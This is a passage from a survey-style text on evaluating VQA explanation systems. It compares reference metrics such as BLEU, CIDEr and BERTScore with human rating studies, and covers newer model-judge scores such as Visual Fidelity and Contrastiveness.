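BERTScore had the highest correlation overall, but it was weak, at 0.293. METEOR did best on VQA-X. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr were not statistically significant. *e-ViL* suggests that this is because VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing.

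Weak agreement on single items also occurs in machine translation. When Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on individual translations, its Pearson correlation with human judgements, which uses scores instead of ranks, was only 0.33 to 0.35. When they compared averages for whole translation systems, it rose to 0.96. So the metrics might still rank explanation systems properly even if they rank individual explanations badly.

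The *e-ViL* results give little support to that hope. The team combined several metrics into one automatic score, which they also used to choose their models' settings. On VQA-X, this score and the human ratings both ranked the team's own system, e-UG, first of four, but they ranked the other three in reverse order. CIDEr alone ranked e-UG third. On VCR, the combined score ranked Wu and Mooney's system well ahead of e-UG, but people preferred e-UG. Four systems are too few to settle the matter, and the human ratings of the lower three on VQA-X were fairly close.

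Vaideeswaran, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA*, found similar problems in their own system. In one example, annotators accepted both the generated explanation and the reference as valid, although the two shared few words. In another, the generated explanation was wrong but almost matched the reference. The system's average BLEU-1 score, which counts only single-word matches, was 0.33 on VQA-E, yet annotators judged that 65% of its explanations led to the predicted answer, excluding questions on which they could not agree.

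These results do not show that the metrics are bad at measuring human-like style, because the *e-ViL* raters judged plausibility (whether an explanation justified the answer), not whether it sounded human. If a metric correctly gave a low score to a stilted but convincing explanation, its correlation with the ratings would fall. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation.

### Effects of the references and the questions

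The number of references matters because each one adds another acceptable wording. Papineni and colleagues used BLEU to score a human translator's work, which got 0.35 against four references but only 0.26 against two. A VQA-X annotator's explanation would also fall well short of a perfect score when compared with other annotators' explanations, so a perfect score is the wrong target for a system.

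CLEVR-X has up to ten references per question, so Salewski and colleagues could vary the number and see when the scores for PJ-X's explanations settled. BLEU-4 reached 95% of its final value with nearly three references per question, while CIDEr reached 95.7% with one. They suggest that TF-IDF makes CIDEr sensitive to important words, such as colours and shapes, and less sensitive to words like "the". They also warn that BLEU-4 may be unreliable on e-SNLI-VE, which has only one reference per test item.

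Three references may not be enough for VQA-X, because human references can differ in the reason they give, and three people may well miss a good reason. The CLEVR-X references for a question differ in their templates, synonyms and the order of objects, but they all contain the same facts.

Salewski and colleagues also found that scores depended on the type of question. PJ-X's METEOR score was 63.3 when the answer was a property such as a colour, 57.3 when it was a number and 55.6 when it was yes or no. The score was 64.9 for questions that required no steps from one object to another and 62.1 for questions that required three. The same system can therefore score lower on average on a dataset with more yes-or-no questions.

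Differences between datasets are much larger. PJ-X scored 87.4 on BLEU-4 and 639.8 on CIDEr for CLEVR-X, but only 22.7 and 82.7 for VQA-X. Salewski and colleagues attribute this to CLEVR-X's tiny vocabulary and longer sentences, which make matches easier. They also argue that this controlled language lets the metrics capture whether an explanation is factually correct and complete, which seems too optimistic. One of their 16-word references describes a cyan cylinder to the right of a purple metallic ball. Changing its fifth word, "cylinder", to "cube" makes the sentence false, but it still scores a BLEU-4 of 82 against the original.

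### Comparing highlighted regions

Some systems also highlight the part of the image that supports the answer. PJ-X does this by producing a map of weights over the image. Park and colleagues took the regions that people had outlined as evidence in each image and merged them into a single map whose weights add up to 1. They then used two measures to compare this map with the one from PJ-X.

Earth mover's distance treats each map as a heap of earth spread over a grid. It is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other:

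EMD(P, Q) = min Σ f_ij d_ij

where f_ij is the amount of earth moved from cell i to cell j, d_ij is the distance between those cells, and the minimum is over all ways of turning P into Q. A lower value means a closer match.

To compute rank correlation, Park and colleagues scaled both maps to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells of each map by weight and correlated the ranks. Unlike the earth mover's distance, rank correlation ignores how far apart the highlighted cells are. If a person marks one cell and the system highlights only the cell beside it, the earth mover's distance is one cell, but the rank correlation is about zero, the same as if the system had highlighted the opposite corner.

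| Map, compared with human markings on VQA-X | Earth mover's distance | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random point | 6.71 | 0.00 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| PJ-X's answering model | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| PJ-X's explanation generator | 2.64 | 0.34 |

An uninformative map with equal weight everywhere does much better on earth mover's distance than a random point, because little of its weight has to move far. The measure is therefore lenient towards vague maps, so it helps to report rank correlation as well.

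The last two rows matter more for faithfulness. The answering model used its own map to choose the answer, while the generator made another map for the explanation. The generator's map, which did not help produce the answer, was closer to what people marked, even though the generator was trained only on human sentences and not on human markings.

Park and colleagues also used VQA-HAT, an earlier dataset of human attention. Its participants sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question about it. The sharpened regions can include places where someone looked and found nothing useful, whereas the VQA-X annotators already knew the answer and only had to mark the evidence for it. Park and colleagues found the VQA-X outlines more precise and describe the irrelevant regions in VQA-HAT as noise, though they could compare the datasets only by looking at examples because few images appear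 in both. PJ-X's rank correlation with VQA-HAT was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for an earlier VQA system.

Those extra regions are noise if the goal is to learn what justifies the answer "surfing", and asking people to mark the board and the wave would work better. But the false starts are part of how people find answers, so VQA-HAT would be a better comparison for a system that searches an image while it reasons.

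### Metrics in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report the same metrics, despite more than a decade of complaints about some of them. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) uses BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore for VQA explanations. Li, Vosselman and Yang (2025) use BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE in *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering*. Their system scored 26.6 on BLEU-4 and 98.4 on CIDEr on VQA-X, compared with the 19.5 and 71.3 they list for PJ-X.

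Related fields also use these metrics. *AVID* (April 2026) uses BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR to compare models' explanations of audio and video with references. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (October 2026) includes BLEU, METEOR, SPICE and BERTScore among its measures. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) covers all six metrics and states that BERTScore correlates strongly with human evaluation. That may be true for descriptions, but it does not describe the *e-ViL* results for explanations well.

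Authors sometimes read too much into small differences in scores. Li, Vosselman and Yang report that their system beat an earlier one by 2.41 CIDEr points on their own dataset, and they present this as a sign of "superior fluency and coherence". CIDEr measures weighted overlap with the reference explanations, so an equally fluent explanation that gave a different reason could have scored much lower.

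They do recognise that these metrics ignore the image, and they propose another, vtS, for systems that also draw boxes around the relevant objects. The first part is the similarity of the texts,

TS = (1 + cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine between embeddings of the generated explanation and the reference. The second part, AP (average precision), measures how well the system's boxes match reference boxes that two annotators had corrected by hand. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

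vtS = 2 · TS · AP / (TS + AP)

vtS is an improvement because a system can't score well with good sentences and badly placed boxes. But a text with a cosine of zero still gets a TS of 0.5, and vtS doesn't compare the sentence itself with the picture. If the boxes are right but the sentence says "frown" where the reference says "smile", vtS can still score it highly, as BERTScore can.

### What a high score is evidence of

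A high score is good evidence that a system writes about the same things as the annotators, in similar words and at a similar length. Salewski and colleagues tested a baseline that gives each VQA-X question an explanation chosen at random from the training data. These human-written explanations scored only 18.4 on ROUGE-L, while the trained systems scored 46 to 47. To score well, an explanation therefore has to suit the question and answer as well as sound like an annotator's.

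An explanation can score well on these metrics without matching the image. *e-ViL* trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write VQA-X explanations from the question and answer, without the image. It scored 41.9 on ROUGE-L and 85.3 on BERTScore. Its BERTScore was higher than those of PJ-X (84.6) and Wu and Mooney's system (85.2), which both used the image. Most of the similarity that the metrics measure on VQA-X can evidently come from guessing what people usually write after a given question and answer, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation fits the image.

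The same experiment shows why similarity to human explanations cannot establish faithfulness. GPT-2 received the answers as input, so its explanations could not describe how those answers were computed, yet they resembled the human references nearly as much as other systems' explanations did.

Low scores are harder to interpret, especially for current VLMs, which write much longer explanations than the annotators did. If a VLM's 60-word explanation contains the annotator's whole explanation, "because she has a big smile on her face", and that is the only reference, its BLEU-4 is about 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the nine words about a frown. The low score reflects a real difference in length, but a person asked to write a paragraph would get a similar score. Researchers could also score human explanations against the same references and compare the VLM's score with the human score.

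## Asking people to rate explanations

A person can see at once that "because her team just scored a goal" is a good reason to think the girl is happy, although it scores poorly on the metrics. Many researchers therefore rely on human judgement to test explanations and treat the metrics as an easier substitute. They mostly use one of two designs. In a blind comparison, judges choose the better of a generated explanation and a human one without knowing which is which. In an absolute rating, judges score each explanation separately.

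### Blind comparison

Park and colleagues took 1,000 VQA-X test questions that PJ-X had answered correctly. For each question, three judges saw PJ-X's explanation and a human one in random order, and decided whether PJ-X's was better, worse or equivalent. At least two of the three judges found PJ-X's explanation equivalent or better for 45.1% of the questions.

A version of PJ-X without the attention map scored 40.1%, and a version trained on image descriptions instead of explanations scored 34.5%. The second figure is surprisingly high, because descriptions don't try to justify any answer and this version's CIDEr score was only half of PJ-X's (36.2 against 73.4). On VQA-X, plain descriptions probably often work as reasons, and many of the human explanations were probably easy to match, given how obvious some of them are. On Park and colleagues' other dataset, about what people in photographs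 are doing, the human explanations are longer and the gap was wider, with PJ-X at 38.2% and the version trained on descriptions at 22.9%.

Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, used a different score. They tested Wu and Mooney's earlier system and a new one that also draws on human explanations of similar questions. For each system they sampled 500 pairs of explanations, one human and one generated. Three crowdworkers per pair said which was the better justification of the answer, or declared a tie. A win earned two points and a tie one point each, and

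score = generated explanations' points / human explanations' points

The earlier system scored 49.5% and the new one 55.6%. A ratio of 0.556 means that the new system's explanations took about 36% of all the points, so people did not necessarily prefer them more than half the time. The earlier system's explanations took about 33%. Wu and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, with 1 for human-level performance, but it would rise above 1 if judges mostly preferred the system's explanations.

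The two scores can't be compared with each other, because they treat ties differently. Here are two invented sets of 100 verdicts:

| Generated one wins | Ties | Human one wins | Equivalent or better | Ratio of points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 50% | 0.38 |

A system that often ties and rarely wins scores just as well on the first measure but much worse on the second. It would help if papers published the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

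Both scores also depend on the quality of the human explanations. A generated explanation can easily beat a dull human one, and a blind comparison can't show whether both explanations were good or both were bad.

### Rating each explanation separately

The *e-ViL* team wanted scores that later researchers could compare with their own, so they published a full procedure. Annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, did the following for each question:

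1. They looked at the image and chose the answer from three options. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who chose wrongly.
2. They read two explanations of the correct answer, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. The instructions suggested thinking of an explanation of their own first.
3. For each explanation, they said whether it justified the answer, given the image and the question. "Yes" scored 1, "weak yes" 2/3, "weak no" 1/3 and "no" 0.
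4. They named any shortcomings: the explanation didn't justify the answer sufficiently, described the image incorrectly, or made no sense.

Answering the question first makes annotators think about it and exposes those who aren't paying attention. The form also rejected contradictory responses, such as a "yes" combined with a shortcoming. An explanation that only restated the answer did not count as valid.

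Three annotators rated each explanation, and its score was the average of their ratings, so a "yes", a "weak yes" and a "weak no" gave 2/3. The team collected ratings for 300 explanations per system and dataset. They tested one system at a time so that one system's bad explanations would not make another's look good. Annotators saw a human explanation beside each generated one, which gave every system the same point of comparison, although the team did not ask them to compare the two.

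On VQA-X, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Source of the explanations | Score |
| --- | --- |
| People | 84.5 |
| e-UG, the team's own system | 71.5 |
| RVT | 67.1 |
| PJ-X | 65.4 |
| Wu and Mooney's system, base version | 63.2 |

The bottom score is an imperfect measure of Wu and Mooney's faithful system. Its code was not public, so the *e-ViL* team rebuilt the base version from the paper. They left out a part of the training that was meant to encourage faithfulness, because it hadn't improved their results, and a filter on the training data, because it was hard to reproduce.

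The human explanations also scored well below 100. About 66% of their ratings were "yes", 25% were "weak yes", and nearly 9% were "weak no" or "no". A system that scored about 85 would therefore match the VQA-X annotators.

RVT's result suggests that a high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation is based on the image. Its explanation generator, GPT-2, receives the names of detected objects but never the image itself, yet it scored higher than two systems that used image features. *e-ViL* interprets this as a sign that GPT-2 can learn to write convincing explanations with little connection to the picture.

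The shortcomings that annotators marked help explain why e-UG beat PJ-X. Across all three datasets, they marked 25.0% of PJ-X's explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 15.9% of e-UG's. The rates for insufficient justification were almost the same, at 26.4% for PJ-X and 25.0% for e-UG. So e-UG's advantage came mostly from describing the images more accurately, and hardly at all from choosing better reasons.

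### Why researchers rate only explanations of correct answers

Park and colleagues and the *e-ViL* team had people rate explanations only where the system had answered correctly, because the human references justify only correct answers. Many papers filter their metric scores for the same reason. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports similar advice to use only correct and sufficiently confident predictions, so that accuracy doesn't affect the explanation's score.

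As with the metrics, this gives each system a different set of questions. *e-ViL* reduced the problem by shuffling each test set once and taking the first 300 questions that each system had answered correctly, so the sets overlapped a good deal. It did not limit the sample to questions that every system had answered correctly, because that would have favoured questions the weakest system could answer.

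A more serious drawback is that people rated only explanations of correct answers. PJ-X's accuracy on VQA-X was 76.4%, so the ratings leave out roughly a quarter of the explanations a user would see, and the user wouldn't know which ones supported wrong answers. Wu and colleagues warn that a system might give a reasonable explanation for an incorrect answer and so persuade people to accept it. A system can do this and still score highly, because its wrong answers aren't rated. Park and colleagues show a case where PJ-X wrongly answered that someone was vacuuming, highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and gave a matching reason.

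The filter also removes some good explanations, because answers that differ from the dataset's are not always wrong. He and colleagues found cases where a VLM's answer was valid, or more specific than the listed ones, but was scored as wrong. Similarly, in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026), models called two memes sarcastic that the dataset labelled as not sarcastic, and both human raters still thought the explanations were good.

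He and colleagues avoid the filter by telling raters not to check whether the answer is correct. In one task, raters see the image and judge whether the explanation's details match it. In another, without seeing the image, they judge whether the explanation supports the answer and rules out the alternatives. Both tasks also make sense for wrong answers. A confident explanation of a wrong answer could do well on the second task and badly on the first.

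### Judging with and without the image

Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, measured how much seeing the picture affects people's ratings. They compared GPT-2 trained on text alone with several versions of their new model, RVT, each of which gives GPT-2 a different kind of visual information. All the models received the correct answer and only had to explain it.

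Three crowdworkers judged each explanation. They first saw only the question, answer and explanation, and decided whether the explanation supported the answer. Then they saw the image and decided again. They also judged whether the explanation mentioned anything that was neither visible nor likely to be in the scene, which is a fairly lenient test of visual fidelity. The researchers merged "weak yes" with "yes" and "weak no" with "no".

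Their VQA questions came from VQA-E, whose references a program made from captions. The figures are percentages for 250 questions:

| Explanations | Support the answer, image hidden | Support the answer, image shown | Mention nothing unrelated to the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with text only | 68.3 | 47.2 | 52.4 |
| Best RVT version | 69.5 | 63.3 | 71.5 |
| VQA-E references | 64.3 | 66.5 | 89.2 |

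When the image was hidden, raters found text-only GPT-2's explanations slightly more convincing than the reference explanations. GPT-2's score fell by 21 points when raters could see the image. Blind users can't see the image either, so they would have no way of telling that about half of the model's sentences mention things that don't belong in the scene.

VCR, which uses film stills, allows a better comparison with people because people wrote its explanations. Those explanations scored 90.7 without the image and only slightly less, 87.2, with it. The scores for text-only GPT-2 fell from 70.6 to 53.1, and those for the best version of RVT fell from 73.9 to 60.9. The same workers gave both judgements, always in the same order, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds. If so, the true effect of the image is larger.

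Explanations that matched the image were also more likely to seem plausible once raters could see the image. Across the models, the Pearson correlation between the two judgements ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 on VQA-E and from 0.62 to 0.78 on VCR. But although the VQA-E references rarely mentioned anything unrelated to the image, a third of them did not support the answer, because they were based on captions that were not meant to justify an answer.

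### A system that matched the human references

In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (2022), Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues started from OFA, a model already trained on many tasks, such as detecting objects and filling in missing parts of images and sentences. They trained it further to write an answer followed by "because" and an explanation, as NLX-GPT does, and called the result OFA-X.

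The study followed the *e-ViL* procedure with a few changes. At least five annotators, all with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, gave each explanation an absolute rating. They also said which of the two explanations they preferred in a blind comparison.

On VQA-X, OFA-X scored 89.5 and the human references 89.9. The year before, e-UG scored 71.5 and the human references 84.5. Because the human references also scored higher in the later study, part of the apparent progress must come from different raters or different questions. As a share of the human score in the same study, e-UG reached 85% and OFA-X 99.6%, which is still a big improvement.

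Annotators favoured the system more clearly when they compared the explanations directly. They preferred OFA-X's explanation 43.9% of the time and the human one 31.1%, and had no preference in the remaining 25.0%. Wu and colleagues' formula would give this result a score of about 1.29. The ratings may not have shown this preference because the scale has only four levels and most explanations were rated near the top. A rater who gives two explanations a "yes" can still prefer one, perhaps for its detail or wording, but Plüster and colleagues did not ask annotators for their reasons.

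OFA-X did much worse on VCR, where it scored 68.9 against 87.6 for the human explanations, which annotators preferred 53.4% of the time. Training on all three datasets together raised the VCR score to 77.3. By 2022, systems had therefore reached the level of the human references on VQA-X, but not on questions that need more inference about a scene. Plüster and colleagues concluded that the field needed harder datasets with better annotations. They also noted that these ratings measure how plausible or persuasive an explanation is, and argued that measuring faithfulness becomes more urgent as explanations become more persuasive.

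### Comparisons with newer models

*Towards Efficient and Robust VQA-NLE Data Generation with Large Vision-Language Models* (Irawan, Winata and colleagues, 2024) examines whether VLMs could replace crowdworkers in building datasets. Ten people each wrote ten sets of a question, an answer and an explanation. Models based on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, also wrote sets. Three annotators then scored a sample of 50 sets per method on five criteria, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

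| Author | Accuracy | Logic | Clarity | Detail | Relevance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), single prompt | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.86 | 2.44 | 2.57 | 2.62 |

The VLM matched people on clarity and trailed them on everything else. The best method, which used a related model and drew a box around the relevant object, averaged 2.65 and beat people on clarity. Explanations from a method that combined several prompts averaged 42 words, compared with 18 for the best method, and lost marks for relevance because they were too detailed. People and models wrote about different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the study is one of the few in VQA to score clarity separately, and its results suggest that VLMs matched people on clarity before they did on other qualities.

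No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people compare a current VLM's explanations with human-written ones for ordinary VQA on photographs. The closest study, *ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025), used charts. Five people wrote explanations of answers to chart questions, then chose between human and model explanations without knowing the source. Of the 100 explanations they preferred, 68 came from a model, though participants complained about length. Five people is a very small group, and they may have recognised explanations they had just written. Charts may also suit models unusually well, because a good explanation is often a short calculation. For example, one explanation in the dataset adds the heights of the two smallest bars and compares the total with the largest bar.

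*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which covers ordinary and odd situations in images, also reports a human evaluation, in which 70.8% of model-written explanations reached more than moderate agreement with human-written ones. The figure was 71.6% for explanations that models either wrote themselves or expanded from a person's. The paper treats this as evidence of similar quality, but two good explanations can fail to agree because they give different reasons, like the goal and the smile.

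Given these results, current VLMs would probably do at least as well as OFA-X in a blind comparison on VQA-X, since they are far more capable. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the length of their explanations could help or hurt them.

### What the rating questions measure

Raters can only answer the question in front of them, and the studies asked different ones.

| Study | What raters decided | Criterion |
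| --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | Whether the generated explanation is better, worse or equivalent | Left open |
| Wu and colleagues | Which explanation better justifies the answer | Plausibility |
| *e-ViL*; Plüster and colleagues | Whether the explanation justifies the answer | Plausibility |
| Marasović and colleagues | Whether it supports the answer, mentions unrelated things and is grammatical | Plausibility, visual fidelity and one part of style |
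| He and colleagues | Whether its details match the image; whether it supports the answer and rules out others | Visual fidelity and plausibility |
| Irawan and colleagues | Accuracy, logic, clarity, detail and relevance | Several, including comprehensibility |

Most of these questions are about plausibility. Raters were never asked whether a person could have written the explanation, or which of two explanations a person did write, although the blind designs would have made these questions easy to add. *e-ViL* instructed annotators to ignore minor errors of grammar and style. This was sensible for a study of justification, but it meant a stilted explanation with a good reason could score as highly as a natural one. OFA-X matched the human references as justifications, but it might still have sounded quite unlike a person.

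In a blind comparison, raters may prefer a system's explanation because it is unlike what a person would write. VQA-X annotators typically wrote fewer than nine words and gave only one reason, so a system that gives two reasons in a fuller sentence may win more often.

Grammar is the only aspect of style that a study in the table measured directly, and it no longer distinguishes models' explanations from people's. In 2020, Marasović and colleagues found that raters judged 96.3% of the VCR explanations from the most grammatical version of RVT to be grammatical, compared with 95.2% of those written by people.

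Researchers in neighbouring fields have started to ask raters more specific questions. Zhou and colleagues had two people rate explanations of 90 memes on seven criteria, including whether the length was appropriate. The separate criteria were useful because they showed that all eight models did better at staying consistent with their own label than at giving concrete evidence for it, a difference that a single overall mark would have hidden. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness", one of the criteria, to mean that the explanation contains nothing made up about the meme, so it is closer to visual fidelity.

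*VisExMEM* (2026) is about systems that score how well a text fits an image and then explain the score. Three annotators rated the explanations of four systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for 300 pairs of images and texts. They gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, visual grounding, clarity and usefulness. They rated each written explanation before seeing any highlighted regions and could not change those marks afterwards, so a persuasive highlight could not improve the rating of a vague sentence. Two annotators' marks for the same item were within one point of each other 89.5% of the time. The study included no human-written explanations, but its design would work for VQA if one of the four explanations came from a person.

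In the designs that VQA researchers have used, even a direct question about clarity may not show how clear an explanation is to someone who knows less than the annotator. An *e-ViL* annotator has seen the image and worked out the answer before reading any explanation, so they can fill in whatever it leaves out. "Because they are Vancouver police" is clear to someone who has just read the banner on the motorcycles, but it may be much harder to use for someone who can't see the photograph or couldn't have answered the question alone.

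## Using AI models to score explanations

A model judge is an AI model that rates the output of another model. If the judge is a vision-language model (VLM), it can take the photograph as input, so it doesn't need a reference explanation for comparison.

Published papers still report BLEU and its relatives, but in everyday evaluation work model judges have largely replaced them. Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, all of whom described automated judges and metrics as a popular way to assess explanations and similar text. The five who worked at large technology companies said that automated judges were almost always their default for open-ended text, because they needed results quickly and human annotation was rarely feasible outside long-term research. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One has people rate a small subset of the data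 and compares those ratings with automated scores for the rest. The sample is small, and three of the nine had never had to evaluate explanations directly, but the reasons they gave are easy to believe. Scoring 4,500 explanations cost He and colleagues about $120 in API calls, or less than three cents each.

Model judges may also detect differences that reference metrics miss. *The Illusion of Competence* compared explanations from VQA systems given an image in either colour or greyscale. People rated the two kinds of explanation at opposite ends of the scale, but the explanations' BERTScores barely differed. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, includes a comparison of metrics with human judgements of answers. For questions about images, correlations fell substantially for every type of metric except model judges, whose correlations stayed around 0.6 to 0.8 on individual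 answers. Those judgements were about whether an answer was correct, which is easier to agree on than whether an explanation is good.

### Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness

He et al. split the scoring of an explanation into small steps that a person can inspect, because nobody can tell how a judge arrived at a single mark out of five. They propose two scores, both between 0 and 1.

The first, Visual Fidelity, is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a verifier confirms. GPT-4o reads the question, answer and explanation, and writes a yes-or-no question for each visual detail that the explanation mentions. A "yes" must mean that the detail is right. The prompt gives the example of an explanation about a cyclist wearing a helmet on a busy street. "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" is a good question, but asking whether the cyclist is concerned about head injuries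 is not, because a photograph can't settle it. GPT-4o then answers each question from the image, and

Visual Fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options. The procedure doesn't use the image at all:

1. GPT-4o masks every mention of an answer option in the explanation. "It's surfing and not windsurfing, because there's no sail" would lose both sports and keep the sail.
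2. GPT-4o turns the question and each option into a statement, such as "The sport is surfing."
3. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gives the probability that the masked explanation implies each statement.

If a₀ is the chosen answer, then

Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies a₀) / Σ P(explanation implies a)

where the sum is over all the options, including a₀. Without the masking, an explanation could score well just by repeating its answer.

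Their example of the clock, in which a VLM wrongly answers "noon", shows both scores at work. The options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn, and the right answer is afternoon. The verifier confirms half of the explanation's visual claims, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The entailment probabilities are 0.01 for morning, 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, with dawn close to zero, so

Contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) = 0.57

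Without the time on the clock, most of what the explanation mentions would fit the afternoon nearly as well. Three older scores, computed without the image, did not reflect this problem. The explanation scored 0.98 for supporting its answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for agreeing with common sense.

### Whether the scores reveal wrong answers

He and colleagues wanted scores that would help someone decide whether to believe a model's answer. They tested such scores on three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o), using 500 questions from each of three datasets: A-OKVQA, VizWiz and MMMU-Pro. VizWiz contains questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photos they took with their phones, and MMMU-Pro has difficult questions from many academic subjects. The models explained their answers after giving them, except on MMMU-Pro, where they reasoned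 before answering.

They used two measures. Discriminability is the average score of explanations for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, so higher is better. Expected calibration error treats the score as the probability that the answer is right. It is zero if, for example, answers whose explanations score about 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. These are averages over the three VLMs:

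| Score | Discriminability, A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Calibration error, all datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for the answer (text only) | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.347 |
| Common-sense plausibility (text only) | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.275 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.254 |
| Visual Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.234 |

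Common-sense plausibility was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if VLMs write equally sensible explanations for both. The new scores did better, especially when multiplied together, but He and colleagues' claim that they almost always beat the old ones is somewhat overstated. Visual Fidelity had lower discriminability than the text-only support score on two of the three datasets. Its calibration error on MMMU-Pro was 0.50, probably because the models often described a diagram accurately and still got the answer wrong.

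The results on VizWiz were poor. For GPT-4o, Contrastiveness had a discriminability of −0.097 and the product −0.082, so explanations of "wrong" answers scored slightly higher on average, although neither difference was statistically significant. He and colleagues mostly blame the dataset's answers. An expert looked at 20 GPT-4o answers that counted as wrong but had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. In one, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" where the dataset listed answers like "tall buildings". The expert judged only five of 20 such answers valid for Qwen and three of 20 for LLaVA.

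Bad labels can't be the only cause, because Contrastiveness also failed to separate LLaVA's right and wrong answers on VizWiz. Another likely cause is that VizWiz has no answer options, so GPT-4o had to generate three wrong ones for each question. When the question was what a bottle contained and the right answer was bacon bits, its wrong answers were a pen, a laser pointer and a small torch. When He and colleagues replaced A-OKVQA's real options with generated ones, the discriminability of Contrastiveness roughly halved for all three models. This is a serious limitation, because most questions people ask about photographs don't come with options.

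For easy questions, the probability LLaVA assigns to its answer may be a simpler signal. On A-OKVQA, this probability had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product of the two scores. On MMMU-Pro, the product had the lower error, at 0.144 compared with 0.356.

### Showing the scores to users

In their main user study, He and colleagues hid the image from participants to imitate a blind user's position. Participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. LLaVA's answers were wrong for half of the 100 questions, which came from A-OKVQA. Each version of the study collected 300 judgements from 30 participants, and some versions also showed a quality score with the explanation.

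| What participants saw | Accuracy, excluding "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and a random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation and Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Explanation and the product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

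The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by 15.4 points. But the random score, used as a control, also cut over-reliance by 10 points. It apparently made people more suspicious in general, since they also rejected more right answers and were more often unsure. The fall in over-reliance therefore overstates what the product contributed. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of the product's effect, because the random score hardly changed accuracy.

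Participants did nearly as well when the researchers labelled the product as Visual Fidelity or Contrastiveness. But replacing the Visual Fidelity number with a list showing which details the verifier had and hadn't confirmed raised accuracy from 62.9% to 68.6%. On VizWiz, where the study tested only Visual Fidelity, accuracy was 59.4% with the explanation alone, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the list. A list lets people decide for themselves whether an unconfirmed detail matters. The participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and the study did not specifically recruit blind people, who may have more practice at judging descriptions they can't check.

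### Looking for missing evidence

An explanation can get full marks for Visual Fidelity by making one true but irrelevant claim. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a third score, Concept Attribution, which starts from the image instead of the explanation. GPT-5.4 uses the image, question and options to list up to seven visible facts that help answer the question. It then checks whether the explanation mentions each one, allowing for paraphrases.

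Concept Attribution = number of listed facts mentioned / number of facts listed

A good list for the clock photograph would include the position of the hands, and the explanation would lose marks for leaving it out.

The score depends heavily on which qualities are listed. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a VLM asked to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep answered "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation scored 1.00 on Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals, although their presence doesn't show which relationship is correct. It scored only 0.33 on Visual Fidelity, partly because a photograph can't confirm general claims about how animals relate to each other. Contrastiveness was the most useful measure here. The entailment model gave 0.915 to "symbiotic" and 0.995 to "competitive", for a score of 0.48, which means the explanation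 supported the correct answer slightly more than the VLM's own.

Hossain and colleagues built these three scores into ExCritique, an interactive tool for browsing large sets of explanations. Sixteen people, mostly PhD students, looked for bad explanations or questionable scores, using ExCritique for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-like interface for another ten. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the other interface (p = 0.04). Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, so the result mainly shows that ExCritique helped people find examples they considered suspicious.

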